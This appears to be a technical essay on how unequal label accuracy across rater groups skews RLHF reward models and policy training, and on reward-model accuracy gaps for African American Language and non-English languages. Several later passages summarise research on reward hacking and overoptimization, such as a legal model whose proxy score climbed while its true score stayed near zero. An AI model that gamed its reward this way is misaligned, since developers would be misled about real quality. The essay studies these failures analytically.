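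If each group supplies half the labels, and A's labels are 90% accurate while B's are 65% accurate, then 62.5% of all labels favor the short answer. Multiplying each group's share of the labels by its accuracy above 50% gives 0.2 for A and 0.075 for B, so A has about 73% of the influence. The reward model scores the short answer higher by a margin of 0.51. With equal accuracy, the margin would be zero.

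| A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Labels for A's answer | A's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 65% | 62.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 90% | 40% | 75% | B's labels also favor A's answer |

Collecting twice as many labels from both groups would not help B, because each group's share of the labels would stay the same. To have as much say as A, B would need to supply eight labels for every three of A's, or about 73% of the total.

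The last row of the table shows that when measurement is biased, for example because most of B's raters guess what is popular, collecting more of their labels can make things worse.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Ghafouri and colleagues warn against this assumption because the less consistent raters in PluriHarms leaned toward permissive ratings. If B's mistakes mostly favor permissive answers, B will lose more influence on questions where it wants a strict answer than on questions where it wants a permissive one.

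Some developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority verdict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says this is common in prominent systems. Keeping only the majority verdict increases A's advantage. If five raters drawn at random from the two groups judge each pair, the majority will favor the short answer about 72% of the time, up from 62.5% for single labels.

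### Answering as a random rater would

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning from one question to many. They prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons gives each person the same average benefit as a much simpler procedure. For each question, the procedure randomly picks one of that question's raters and gives the answer that rater would choose, mistakes included.

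This is because training stops adjusting the model once each feature has the same average in the model's choices as in the raters' choices. For example, if the answers raters chose average 120 words, the answers the model chooses will too. If everyone's benefit depends on such features in a simple enough way, matching these averages also matches the benefits.

The theorem assumes that each person's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as length or formality. It also assumes that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. Real training can push the model further toward the higher-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the result is only approximate if training also changes how the model represents answers, as it often does.

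They don't discuss groups with different label accuracy. But the theorem holds for any pattern of recorded choices, so we can infer what happens in the example. Half the time, the procedure picks a rater from A, who gives A's answer 90% of the time. The other half of the time, it picks a rater from B, who gives A's answer by mistake 35% of the time. So A's answer comes up 62.5% of the time overall, as before.

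Two other results in the same paper support this reading. If every rater always chose the answer they preferred, a group's influence would depend only on its share of the labels. If choices are not perfectly consistent, a rater can gain influence by exaggerating, or choosing as if they cared more than they do. Someone whose preference has a margin of 2 picks their favorite 88% of the time, but would pick it 98% of the time if they acted as if the margin were 4. Noisy recording has the opposite effect, making people look as if they care less.

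How much this matters depends on how often people want opposite things. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences in four datasets. In Community Alignment and a collection of trolley problems, people often disagreed about which option was better. In choices about allocating kidneys and donated food, they mostly agreed on which option was better but differed in how strongly they preferred it.

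### When both groups want the same answer

If A and B both want the short answer and their accuracies are still 90% and 65%, 77.5% of the labels favor it and the margin is 1.24. The margin would be 2.20 if both groups had 90% accuracy, so B's noise makes the preference look weaker, but it can't reverse the choice as long as B's accuracy is above 50%. B gains from sharing a model with A, because B's labels alone would give a margin of only 0.62.

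This argument assumes that the reward model can give every answer whatever score fits best. Real reward models calculate scores from a limited set of parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater prefers the same one. Training fits the model to all the comparisons at once, so the model may get a unanimous one wrong if that lets it fit others better. The proof uses a simple linear model and shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are.

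### Inaccurate or indifferent?

So far, group B has clearly preferred the long answer, but its labels have recorded that preference poorly. B's raters might instead choose the long answer 65% of the time because they only slightly prefer it. The formula from Liu, Shi and Sun multiplies the margin by the rater's precision, k, and only the product can be estimated from the labels. A margin of 2 with a k of 0.31 gives 65%, and so does a margin of 0.62 with a k of 1.

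Asking raters the same question twice can distinguish a noisy group from a divided one, but it can't distinguish the two cases here, because B's raters would match their own earlier choice about 54.5% of the time in both.

Other evidence might help distinguish careless recording from a weak preference. If B's raters almost always pass test questions in which one answer is obviously wrong, careless recording is an unlikely explanation for the 65%, and a weak preference is more plausible. Halpern and colleagues point out that how long people take to choose can also reveal how strongly they feel. But a rater may be slow because the software is hard to use, as it was for many older raters in Community Alignment, and a developer could mistake that slowness for indifference.

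### Should weak preferences count for less?

There is a respectable argument that weak preferences should count for less. If long answers would help B a little and short ones would help A a lot, choosing short answers does more good overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that if society's preferences follow the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual benefits. A weak preference adds little to that sum.

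On this view, pooling weights the groups correctly only by luck, because the right weights depend on why B's figure is 65%, and the labels are identical whatever the reason. Suppose the 65% faithfully reflects a weak preference. A's margin is then 2.20 and B's is 0.62, so with equal numbers A has 78% of the total strength of preference, slightly more than the 73% it gets from pooling. If the 65% instead comes from recording errors and both groups care equally, A should have 50% of the influence but still gets 73%.

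The difference can change the outcome. If B's weak preference is real and B supplies 75% of the labels, then 51% of all labels favor the long answer, even though the short answer would benefit people more in total.

The argument for counting weak preferences less also requires a common scale for comparing people's benefits. People's choices don't provide one, because someone who chooses decisively about everything may not benefit more than someone who hesitates. Some people also care about how benefits are distributed, as well as their total. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them ranks the first answer higher.

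How much weight a noisy label should get also depends on what the label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes projects that treat labels as evidence. In one, Google DeepMind asked raters whether answers broke particular rules, such as a rule against giving financial advice. When a question has a correct answer, it makes sense to give less weight to people who often get it wrong, but when the question is what people want, they shouldn't have less say just because an interface records their wishes badly.

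### What pooled choices hide even when they are accurate

Pooled choices can mislead even when every choice is recorded correctly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of users slightly prefer one answer, scoring it 1 against 0.5 for the alternative. The other 10% find it offensive and score it −10 against 0.5. The offensive answer averages −0.1 and the alternative 0.5. But about 56% of recorded choices would favor the offensive answer, because the offended users can only choose the alternative every time, however much they dislike the offensive one.

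Shirali and colleagues prove that if the data don't record who made each choice, no method is guaranteed to beat chance at ranking two answers by average benefit for every possible population. This is true however many comparisons a developer collects.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how costly this can be. They define *distortion* as the highest average benefit a policy could achieve divided by the average benefit the trained policy does achieve, in the worst case. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and everyone has the same precision k. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

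(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

When k is 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method can end up with only about 40% of the achievable benefit.

The proof uses a small group with a strong preference and a large group with a weak one. Suppose 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The special answer then has an average benefit of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. But with k at 5, the recorded choices between any two answers split almost exactly 50–50, so the special answer can't be identified from the pooled data. If there are many answers, a method will rarely find it.

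When k is large, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about k, roughly twice this minimum. The distortion can grow exponentially with k if developers keep the policy close to its starting point and raters compared answers very different from those the policy tends to produce. The reward model then fits the common comparisons well and the rare ones badly, although the policy may have to choose between answers like those in the rare ones.

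An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It skips the scores and trains a policy that no other allowed policy can beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on their pooled choices ranked answers in the same order as the users' average score in 89.6% of test cases. Training only on choices where all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%.

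### When more noise helps

Under the distortion formula, the minimum distortion gets worse as people choose more consistently. If people always pick the answer they prefer, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. Some inconsistency is informative because people waver more when their preference is weak.

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups score three answers:

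| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

With enough pooled data, a reward model that can score each answer freely ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. Voting theorists call this the *Borda count*. At the usual noise level (k = 1), answer 1 comes first. If everyone's choices become noisier (k = 0.5), answer 2, which has the highest average, comes first.

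Careless recording still isn't useful, because misclicks are just as likely whether a person cares a lot or a little, so they can't be used to infer strength of preference. The extra noise in the example also affected both groups equally, whereas noise in only one group's labels would shift influence to the other group.

The Borda count also depends on which answers developers ask people to compare. Using estimates from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top choice for 9%. A group can therefore lose influence through the choice of comparisons, even if its labels are perfectly accurate.

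### How much more information would help?

A developer could learn more by linking the choices each person makes. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each person would have to repeat a comparison before a developer could rank AI models by average benefit. Halving the smallest difference in average benefit adds only a fixed number of repeats, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by that difference. But many datasets contain few choices per person. The public comparison website Chatbot Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

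Aiyer and Shao assume that k is known and is the same for everyone. If B's precision is lower for an unknown reason, developers can still estimate only the product of precision and margin from repeated choices. Repeated choices would help them account for how strong preferences are within a group whose members choose equally carefully, but wouldn't correct for a group whose choices the system records badly.

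Another improvement is to use group membership to give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that, with enough data, their method for doing this meets the minimum distortion bound for every group at once, including groups that overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treats everyone alike. The test generated comparisons from the ratings with the same precision for everyone, and the guarantee also assumes equal precision, so neither addresses unequal accuracy.

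### A simulation of preference averaging

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, trained a reward model on 60 simulated raters with conflicting tastes. One group of 20 preferred concise answers, another detailed answers and the third technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. The reward model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and the researchers didn't use it to train a policy.

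The model trained on everyone's choices agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the other two 41.2% and 40.3%. When the researchers sorted raters into three clusters by their choices and trained a separate model for each, agreement rose to between 63.5% and 73.1%.

This clearly shows that one model can't satisfy groups with conflicting tastes, but it is weak evidence about noise. Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the majority and the others minorities, although all three were the same size. They also call the setting "noise-free", but the raters followed their group's taste only 80% to 85% of the time.

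Unequal accuracy probably explains little of the gap. The technical group was 80% consistent and the other two were 85%. Applying the pull formula loosely to three groups gives the technical group 30% of the influence and each of the others 35%. The paper doesn't report which group was served best, so we can't check even this small difference. The test data came from only about 15 raters, so chance may also explain part of the gap.

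A better test would use two groups of equal size with opposite tastes and reduce the accuracy of only one group's labels. If the formula is right, lowering that group's accuracy from 90% to 65% should cut its influence from 50% to about 27%.

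## Does training then work harder for the people measured best?

When groups disagree about the same question, the group with noisier labels has less influence over a shared reward model. But a prompt's language, vocabulary or subject often reveals something about who wrote it. The reward model can then learn separate scores for group A's and group B's prompts, so that neither group's preferences affect the other's scores. If B's labels are noisier, B can still end up worse off, because the noise weakens the reward for changing the policy's answers to B's prompts.

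### One penalty, two margins

Suppose each question has two possible answers, everyone who asks it prefers the same one, and both groups care equally. As before, labels are 90% accurate for group A and 65% accurate for group B. With plenty of labels, the reward model therefore fits a margin of 2.20 on A's prompts and 0.62 on B's.

Under RLHF's penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability × exp(reward / β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by exp(margin / β). With β at 0.5, the odds rise 81-fold on A's prompts and 3.4-fold on B's. If both answers start out equally likely, A's users get the answer they prefer 98.8% of the time after training, and B's users 77.5%. In this example, training changes the policy more for the people it measures best, moving it about four times as far from its starting point on A's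 prompts as on B's, by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

B fares much worse if the preferred answer starts at less than even odds. From a starting probability of 10%, that answer would reach 90% on A's prompts but only 28% on B's.

The table shows what happens as developers weaken the penalty, assuming an even start. It also includes a third group with biased labels, only 40% of which match what the group's members want.

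| β | A: 90% of labels correct | B: 65% correct | Biased group: 40% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 57.7% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 77.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | 92.2% | 16.5% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 1.7% |

At β = 1, the policy gives the preferred answer exactly as often as the raters recorded it. As β falls toward zero, the gap between A and B closes, because even a small margin favors the right answer. For the biased group, the margin favors the wrong answer, so stronger optimization makes the policy give that answer more often.

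The same predictions apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun show that its objective has the same optimum as training with a reward model.

Weakening the penalty helps B only if the reward model has learned which answer B prefers. Suppose it had to learn each question separately from five labels. On about 24% of B's questions, most of the five labels would be wrong, compared with 1% of A's. Once the reward model has learned these mistakes, they no longer average out, and a policy with a weak penalty will follow them as it follows bias. Real reward models do better by sharing information across questions, but *CleanRM* warns that they can also memorize wrong labels and pass the errors on to the policy.

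### Small margins slow training down

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran long enough, but developers usually stop after a few passes through the data. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. In the example above, the first steps of training would shift the policy about 3.5 times as fast on A's prompts as on B's, so stopping early could leave B further behind than the table suggests.

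Their experiments support the theory. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models, with a separate, high-quality reward model standing in for the truth. A reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores produced slower improvement than less accurate ones with more widely spread scores. Across the reward models, true improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers.

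Razin and colleagues compared whole training runs, not different users' prompts within one run, so applying their result to groups of users is an inference. They also found that the inaccurate teachers' advantage could be temporary. With enough training, true quality stopped improving sooner under those teachers and sometimes fell.

### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Developers can also optimize by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters here, so small differences between scores do no harm by themselves. But errors in individual scores can put the wrong answer on top.

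Suppose the system generates 16 answers to each prompt, and their true quality follows a bell curve. The scores have a reliability of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, and we standardize them so that both groups' scores have the same average and spread. The highest of 16 scores will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average. Part of that height is luck, so the true gain is smaller:

true gain = √reliability × 1.77

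The gain is about 1.68 standard deviations for A's users and 1.25 for B's. B's users would need the best of nearly 70 answers to gain as much as A's.

More optimization doesn't close this gap. As the system generates more answers, both gains grow, but B's stays at about three-quarters of A's, so the absolute difference widens. In the earlier calculation, the noise averaged out over many labels. Here each answer has only one score, and generating more answers doesn't make any score more accurate.

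### What economists found first

Economists studied similar problems in workplaces decades ago. In 1972, Edmund Phelps analyzed employers who judge applicants by a test that is noisier for one group. A sensible employer discounts a noisy score, using the rule

estimated ability = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

If both groups have the same average, an applicant who scores 20 points above average gets an estimate 18 points above average when the test's reliability is 0.9, but only 10 points above when the reliability is 0.5.

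Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977 that this rule doesn't lower the noisier group's average pay. It underpays the group's strongest members and overpays its weakest. The group as a whole loses only under further assumptions, such as that employers dislike risk.

B has no such compensation in RLHF. Noisy labels make good answers look worse and bad answers look better than they are, so training pushes the policy less strongly to replace the bad answers with good ones.

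Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described another effect in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort among tasks, some easier to measure than others, and paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. An employer may therefore do better with weak incentives, or even a fixed wage.

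Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training. They prove that a model with limited effort will put too little of it into any quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. Suppose a designer values two qualities equally, the evaluation covers only one, and the evaluation and the designer's real aims have equal influence on the model's behavior. The model then acts as if the uncovered quality were worth half as much as the covered one. If returns grow with the square root of effort, it will put 80% of its effort into the covered quality and 20% into the other.

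Wang and Huang's theorem is about qualities of an answer, not groups of people. It would apply to A and B only if they competed for something limited. They don't compete in the penalized calculation, because each prompt has its own optimum, so measuring A better doesn't make B's answers worse. In a real system, A's and B's prompts share the model's parameters, the computing budget and the developers' attention, so some competition is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show how much.

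### Optimizing hard for the wrong thing

So far, poor measurement has mostly meant weaker optimization. It can also mean strong optimization for a faulty score, known as *overoptimization*. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies against reward models, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true score rose with the square root of the distance, then leveled off or fell.

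*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO deteriorates similarly when the policy moves too far, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

*Better Call Reward* (October 2026) reports an extreme example, in which a legal-reasoning model was trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true score stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy score averaged 1.02 and the true score averaged 0.03. A developer who looked only at the proxy would think that these users had gained a great deal.

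Rare but large scoring errors are especially dangerous. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimization can become useless or harmful when extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. Suppose scores are perfect except that one answer in a hundred gets a huge bonus by mistake. Choosing the best-scoring of 16 answers then yields an average true gain of about 1.5 standard deviations. Choosing from 256 yields only 0.8, because the larger batch nearly always contains a mistake. With perfect scores, the gain would rise from 1.8 to 2.8. If such mistakes are more common on B's prompts, extra optimization could help A and harm B.

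The amount of data also limits how much optimization is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the true gain in standard deviations can't exceed

√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2m))

where K is the policy's distance from its starting point and m is the expected number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Suppose A has 10,000 relevant comparisons and B has 100. The most A can gain is 4.5 standard deviations, and the most B can gain is 3.3. Having a hundredth of the data thus lowers B's ceiling by only about a quarter. But B reaches its ceiling at a distance of 5.3 and A at 9.9. Moving the policy equally far for both groups would therefore give B nothing more after about halfway, while leaving it exposed to the reward model's mistakes.

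They tested how gains grow with data by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a much larger model again standing in for people. As predicted, the best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This form explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, whereas growth in direct proportion to the data explained 57%. The pattern held when noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse. The experiment didn't compare groups of users, so the figures for A and B come only from applying the theory.

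This is an argument for optimizing less on B's prompts. If the reward model predicts B's preferences poorly, small margins keep the policy closer to its starting point, where it does less damage.

### GRPO removes the brake

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales rewards during training. For each prompt, the policy generates a batch of answers, often eight or sixteen. Each answer then receives an *advantage*:

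advantage = (its reward − the batch average) / the batch's standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose half the answers in each batch are good and half are bad. Their scores differ by 2.20 on A's prompts and 0.62 on B's, so the standard deviations are 1.10 and 0.31. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, because multiplying all the scores for a prompt by the same number doesn't change the advantages. If noise has only shrunk B's margins, GRPO will train as hard on B's prompts as on A's.

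But GRPO also magnifies meaningless differences in reward. If two kinds of answer are equally good but an accident of training leads the reward model to score one kind 0.02 higher, GRPO will favor that kind as strongly as if the margin were 2.20. A group with a less accurate reward model can therefore get as much optimization as other groups but benefit less from it. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small margins again have small effects on training, whether they reflect real differences in quality or errors in the reward model.

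Rescaling can also distort predictions of uncertain events. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made models overconfident when outcomes depended partly on chance, while training without rescaling kept their stated probabilities accurate. This could matter for groups whose recorded outcomes are noisier, but the study doesn't appear to have tested that.

When a program marks each answer right or wrong, however, the strength of GRPO's update equals the standard deviation of the marks, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. In a batch of eight answers, the strength is 0.50 if four are right, 0.33 if one is right, and zero if all or none are right. A third method, DAPO, discards batches in which all the marks are the same, since the model learns nothing from them.

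A faulty checker can therefore stop training on some people's problems. Suppose the policy answers correctly half the time for both A and B, but the checker recognizes only a fifth of the right answers to B's problems because they use unfamiliar notation. B's recorded success rate is then 10%, and 43% of B's batches of eight answers will have none marked right and so produce no update. Fewer than 1% of A's batches will have all eight answers marked the same. When B's batches produce an update, it will reward using notation the checker recognizes as well as solving the problem.

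### A personalized version of GRPO

In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary GRPO favors dominant preferences. Their method, P-GRPO, compares each reward with the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for users with similar preferences, instead of the average and standard deviation of the current batch.

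Their worked example doesn't show the benefit they claim. Three groups have success rates of 90%, 10% and 50%, and under GRPO their advantages have average sizes of 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00. They say P-GRPO corrects this imbalance, but if every prompt in a group has the same success rate, the group's average and standard deviation match those of a typical batch, so P-GRPO gives the same three averages. The methods differ only when some of a group's prompts are harder than others or have more widely spread scores.

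The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a model with 8 billion parameters had to predict which of four movies a person watched next. The researchers sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Correct predictions | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO rescaled by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
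| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO improved accuracy by 3.8 points but narrowed the gap by only 1.2. Elsewhere the paper gives accuracies of 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO, a difference of 2 points, on what seems to be the same four-choice task. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so it depended on grouping users sensibly. Variational preference learning, which infers each user's preferences from data, was almost as accurate but worked much worse for some clusters than for others.

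The clusters differed in taste, and nothing suggests that the data recorded some people's viewing less accurately, so the experiment doesn't show what P-GRPO would do for a poorly measured group. In principle, P-GRPO would amplify accidental differences less than GRPO does. Dividing by B's usual standard deviation of 0.31 would still make up for B's small margins, but it would turn an accidental difference of 0.02 into advantages of only about +0.03 and −0.03.

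### Tasks that a program can check

People who use a chatbot for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, may benefit most if those tasks give training a more accurate and plentiful signal than tasks like writing a condolence letter.

Many requests are of this kind. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 English prompts from a public website where people compare chatbots. Of these, 32.5% concerned coding and 8.1% mathematics, compared with 6.8% for creative writing. More than half had no specific topic label, and the site's visitors may be more technical than most users.

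The closest evidence comes from research on combining rewards. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that adding several rewards with fixed weights can steer training toward those that are easier to earn or give feedback more often, even when each reward is meaningful. Suppose a program's pass-or-fail mark has a standard deviation of 0.5 across answers, and an independent score for clear explanations has a standard deviation of 0.05. The explanation score supplies only about 1% of the variance in the total. This training helps an expert who only needs working code much more than a beginner who needs the explanation.

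No study seems to have measured whether checkable rewards benefit some groups of users more than others. Faster progress on mathematics and code wouldn't settle the question, because developers may also put more money and better data into those subjects. Skills learned in them may carry over to other tasks, so someone who never asks for code could still benefit from a model that has learned to check its own reasoning.

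## Do reward models judge some people's language less accurately?

Many reward models are public, so outsiders can test them. They may find that a reward model picks the worse answer more often in one dialect than in another, or that it gives different scores to texts with the same meaning. Neither result shows that people who speak the dialect get worse answers. Researchers have to test a finished chatbot to find that out.

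### African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 popular reward models on it. They started from RewardBench, a standard benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. Human raters chose the better answer for some prompts. For others, the benchmark counts a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's. The researchers removed items that contained computer code, which left 1,843.

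They then rewrote every prompt and answer in AAL with two sets of ten automatic rules. One set changes the grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The other changes spellings to reflect pronunciation. A reward model got an item right if it scored the better answer above the worse one.

Accuracy averaged about 78% on the original items and 74% on the versions rewritten in AAL. All 17 reward models did worse on the rewritten items, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. If a developer generated two answers like these for each prompt and kept the higher-scoring one, AAL speakers would get the worse answer 26% of the time instead of 22%. Some of the new mistakes were serious. For example, one reward model correctly favored a refusal to reveal the partner's PIN in the original version but favored the answer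 "1234" in the AAL version.

The main weakness is that nobody labeled the rewritten items, so Mire and colleagues assume that the better answer is still better after rewriting. Earlier checks by AAL speakers give this assumption some support. Three speakers found that each grammar rule produced acceptable results at least 91% of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAL gave the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

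The rules can introduce many errors into a long answer. In the published examples, "types of financial crimes" became "tops of financial crimes", and "manage" became "manned" in advice about negative feelings. When a prompt asked for 45 divided by 9, the rules turned the correct answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". A reward model preferred the wrong answer, 22.5, but a human rater might also have hesitated over that wording.

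Mire and colleagues also checked whether reward models score a text higher in mainstream English than in AAL. All 17 did with the automatic rewrites, but with 2,365 pairs in which people had produced both versions, six favored mainstream English, nine favored AAL and two had no significant preference. Most of these texts were tweets, and they came without prompts, so scoring them was an unusual task for a reward model. Still, the contrast suggests that awkward rewriting lowered some of the scores. The awkwardness may also explain part of the 4-point drop in accuracy.

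Poor coverage of AAL in the training data is another likely cause. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public datasets used to train these reward models. On average, it gave the texts a 5% to 8% probability of being AAL, compared with 39% for AAL written by people.

The reward models also scored replies in mainstream English above replies in AAL when the prompt was in AAL. This isn't necessarily a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

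### A preference that changes with the task

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) suggests that reward models do not simply penalize AAL. It tested ten other reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard American English and AAL. The correct answer was identical in both versions, so only the dialect of the question changed.

Eight of the ten gave significantly different average scores to the two versions. Five of these favored standard English and three favored AAL. The direction also depended on the task:

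| Task | Average score in standard English minus score in AAL |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These effects were all small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Every reward model favored standard English on some tasks and AAL on others. The starting model also mattered. Of two similar reward models from the research institute Ai2, the one built on a language model not yet trained to follow instructions favored standard English by 0.41, and the one built on a version with that training favored AAL by 0.19.

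Yang also had the reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question asking for "the greatest thing ever". Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". But these words also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" makes little sense as an answer to that question. The result is some evidence against a blanket penalty on dialect words, but little evidence of how the models score ordinary replies.

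It is also unclear how much a gap like Yang's would affect training. RLHF compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a fixed amount to all their scores changes nothing. Suppose a correct and an incorrect answer score 3 and 1 when the question is in standard English, and 2.5 and 0.5 when it is in AAL. Yang's method would give a gap of 0.5, but the margin between the answers is 2 in both dialects, so the gap would not affect training. If the AAL scores were instead 3 and 2, the method would give no gap, because it uses only the correct answer's score, even though the margin would have halved. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues is closer to what matters for training, despite its doubtful labels.

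### Accuracy in other languages

Differences between languages can be much larger. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed items that had translated badly. They tested three kinds of evaluator: chatbots prompted to act as judges, trained reward models, and DPO models, whose probabilities can serve as scores. The table shows the accuracy of one evaluator of each kind.

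| Language | GPT-4 Turbo (prompted judge) | URM Llama 3.1 8B (reward model) | Tülu 2 13B (DPO model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 85.2% | 76.9% | 72.2% |
| Spanish | 84.7% | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| Chinese | 83.1% | 79.0% | 69.3% |
| Hindi | 83.2% | 72.9% | 59.4% |
| Hebrew | 82.4% | 64.0% | 59.8% |
| Persian | 81.9% | 74.2% | 57.5% |

When prompted judges moved from English to other languages, their accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, while the other two kinds of reward model lost more than 8. Among the ten best evaluators, accuracy fell least on reasoning (2.3 points) and most on ordinary chat (6.2 points). These models are old, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

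The reference labels are less reliable outside English because Gureja and colleagues carried them over from the English originals. A poor translation can make the better answer worse, and the evaluators were more accurate when the translations were better. Hindi speakers might also prefer a different answer from the one English-speaking raters chose. A low score in Hindi could therefore mean that the reward model judges Hindi poorly, that the translation is bad, or that the label doesn't reflect what Hindi speakers prefer.

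The benchmark may also understate the problem for smaller languages. All of its languages have at least a moderate amount of training data, so it can't show how reward models handle a language with very little.

### Higher scores for the same answer

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to compare the scores that four reward models and four prompted judges gave the same answers in different languages. Answers tended to score higher in languages with less text on the web. Among the prompted judges, the highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom.

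Differences in how a reward model scores each language matter when a developer uses one cutoff for all of them. On safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a single cutoff, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A filter using that cutoff would let through far more bad answers in Ukrainian than in English.

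Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluators score lower-resource languages "more generously", but they scored only the worse answer in each pair, so another explanation is possible. A reward model that is less accurate in Ukrainian may fail to detect a bad answer's flaws and score it closer to the average. Scoring the better answers too would show whether all Ukrainian answers score too high or only the bad ones.

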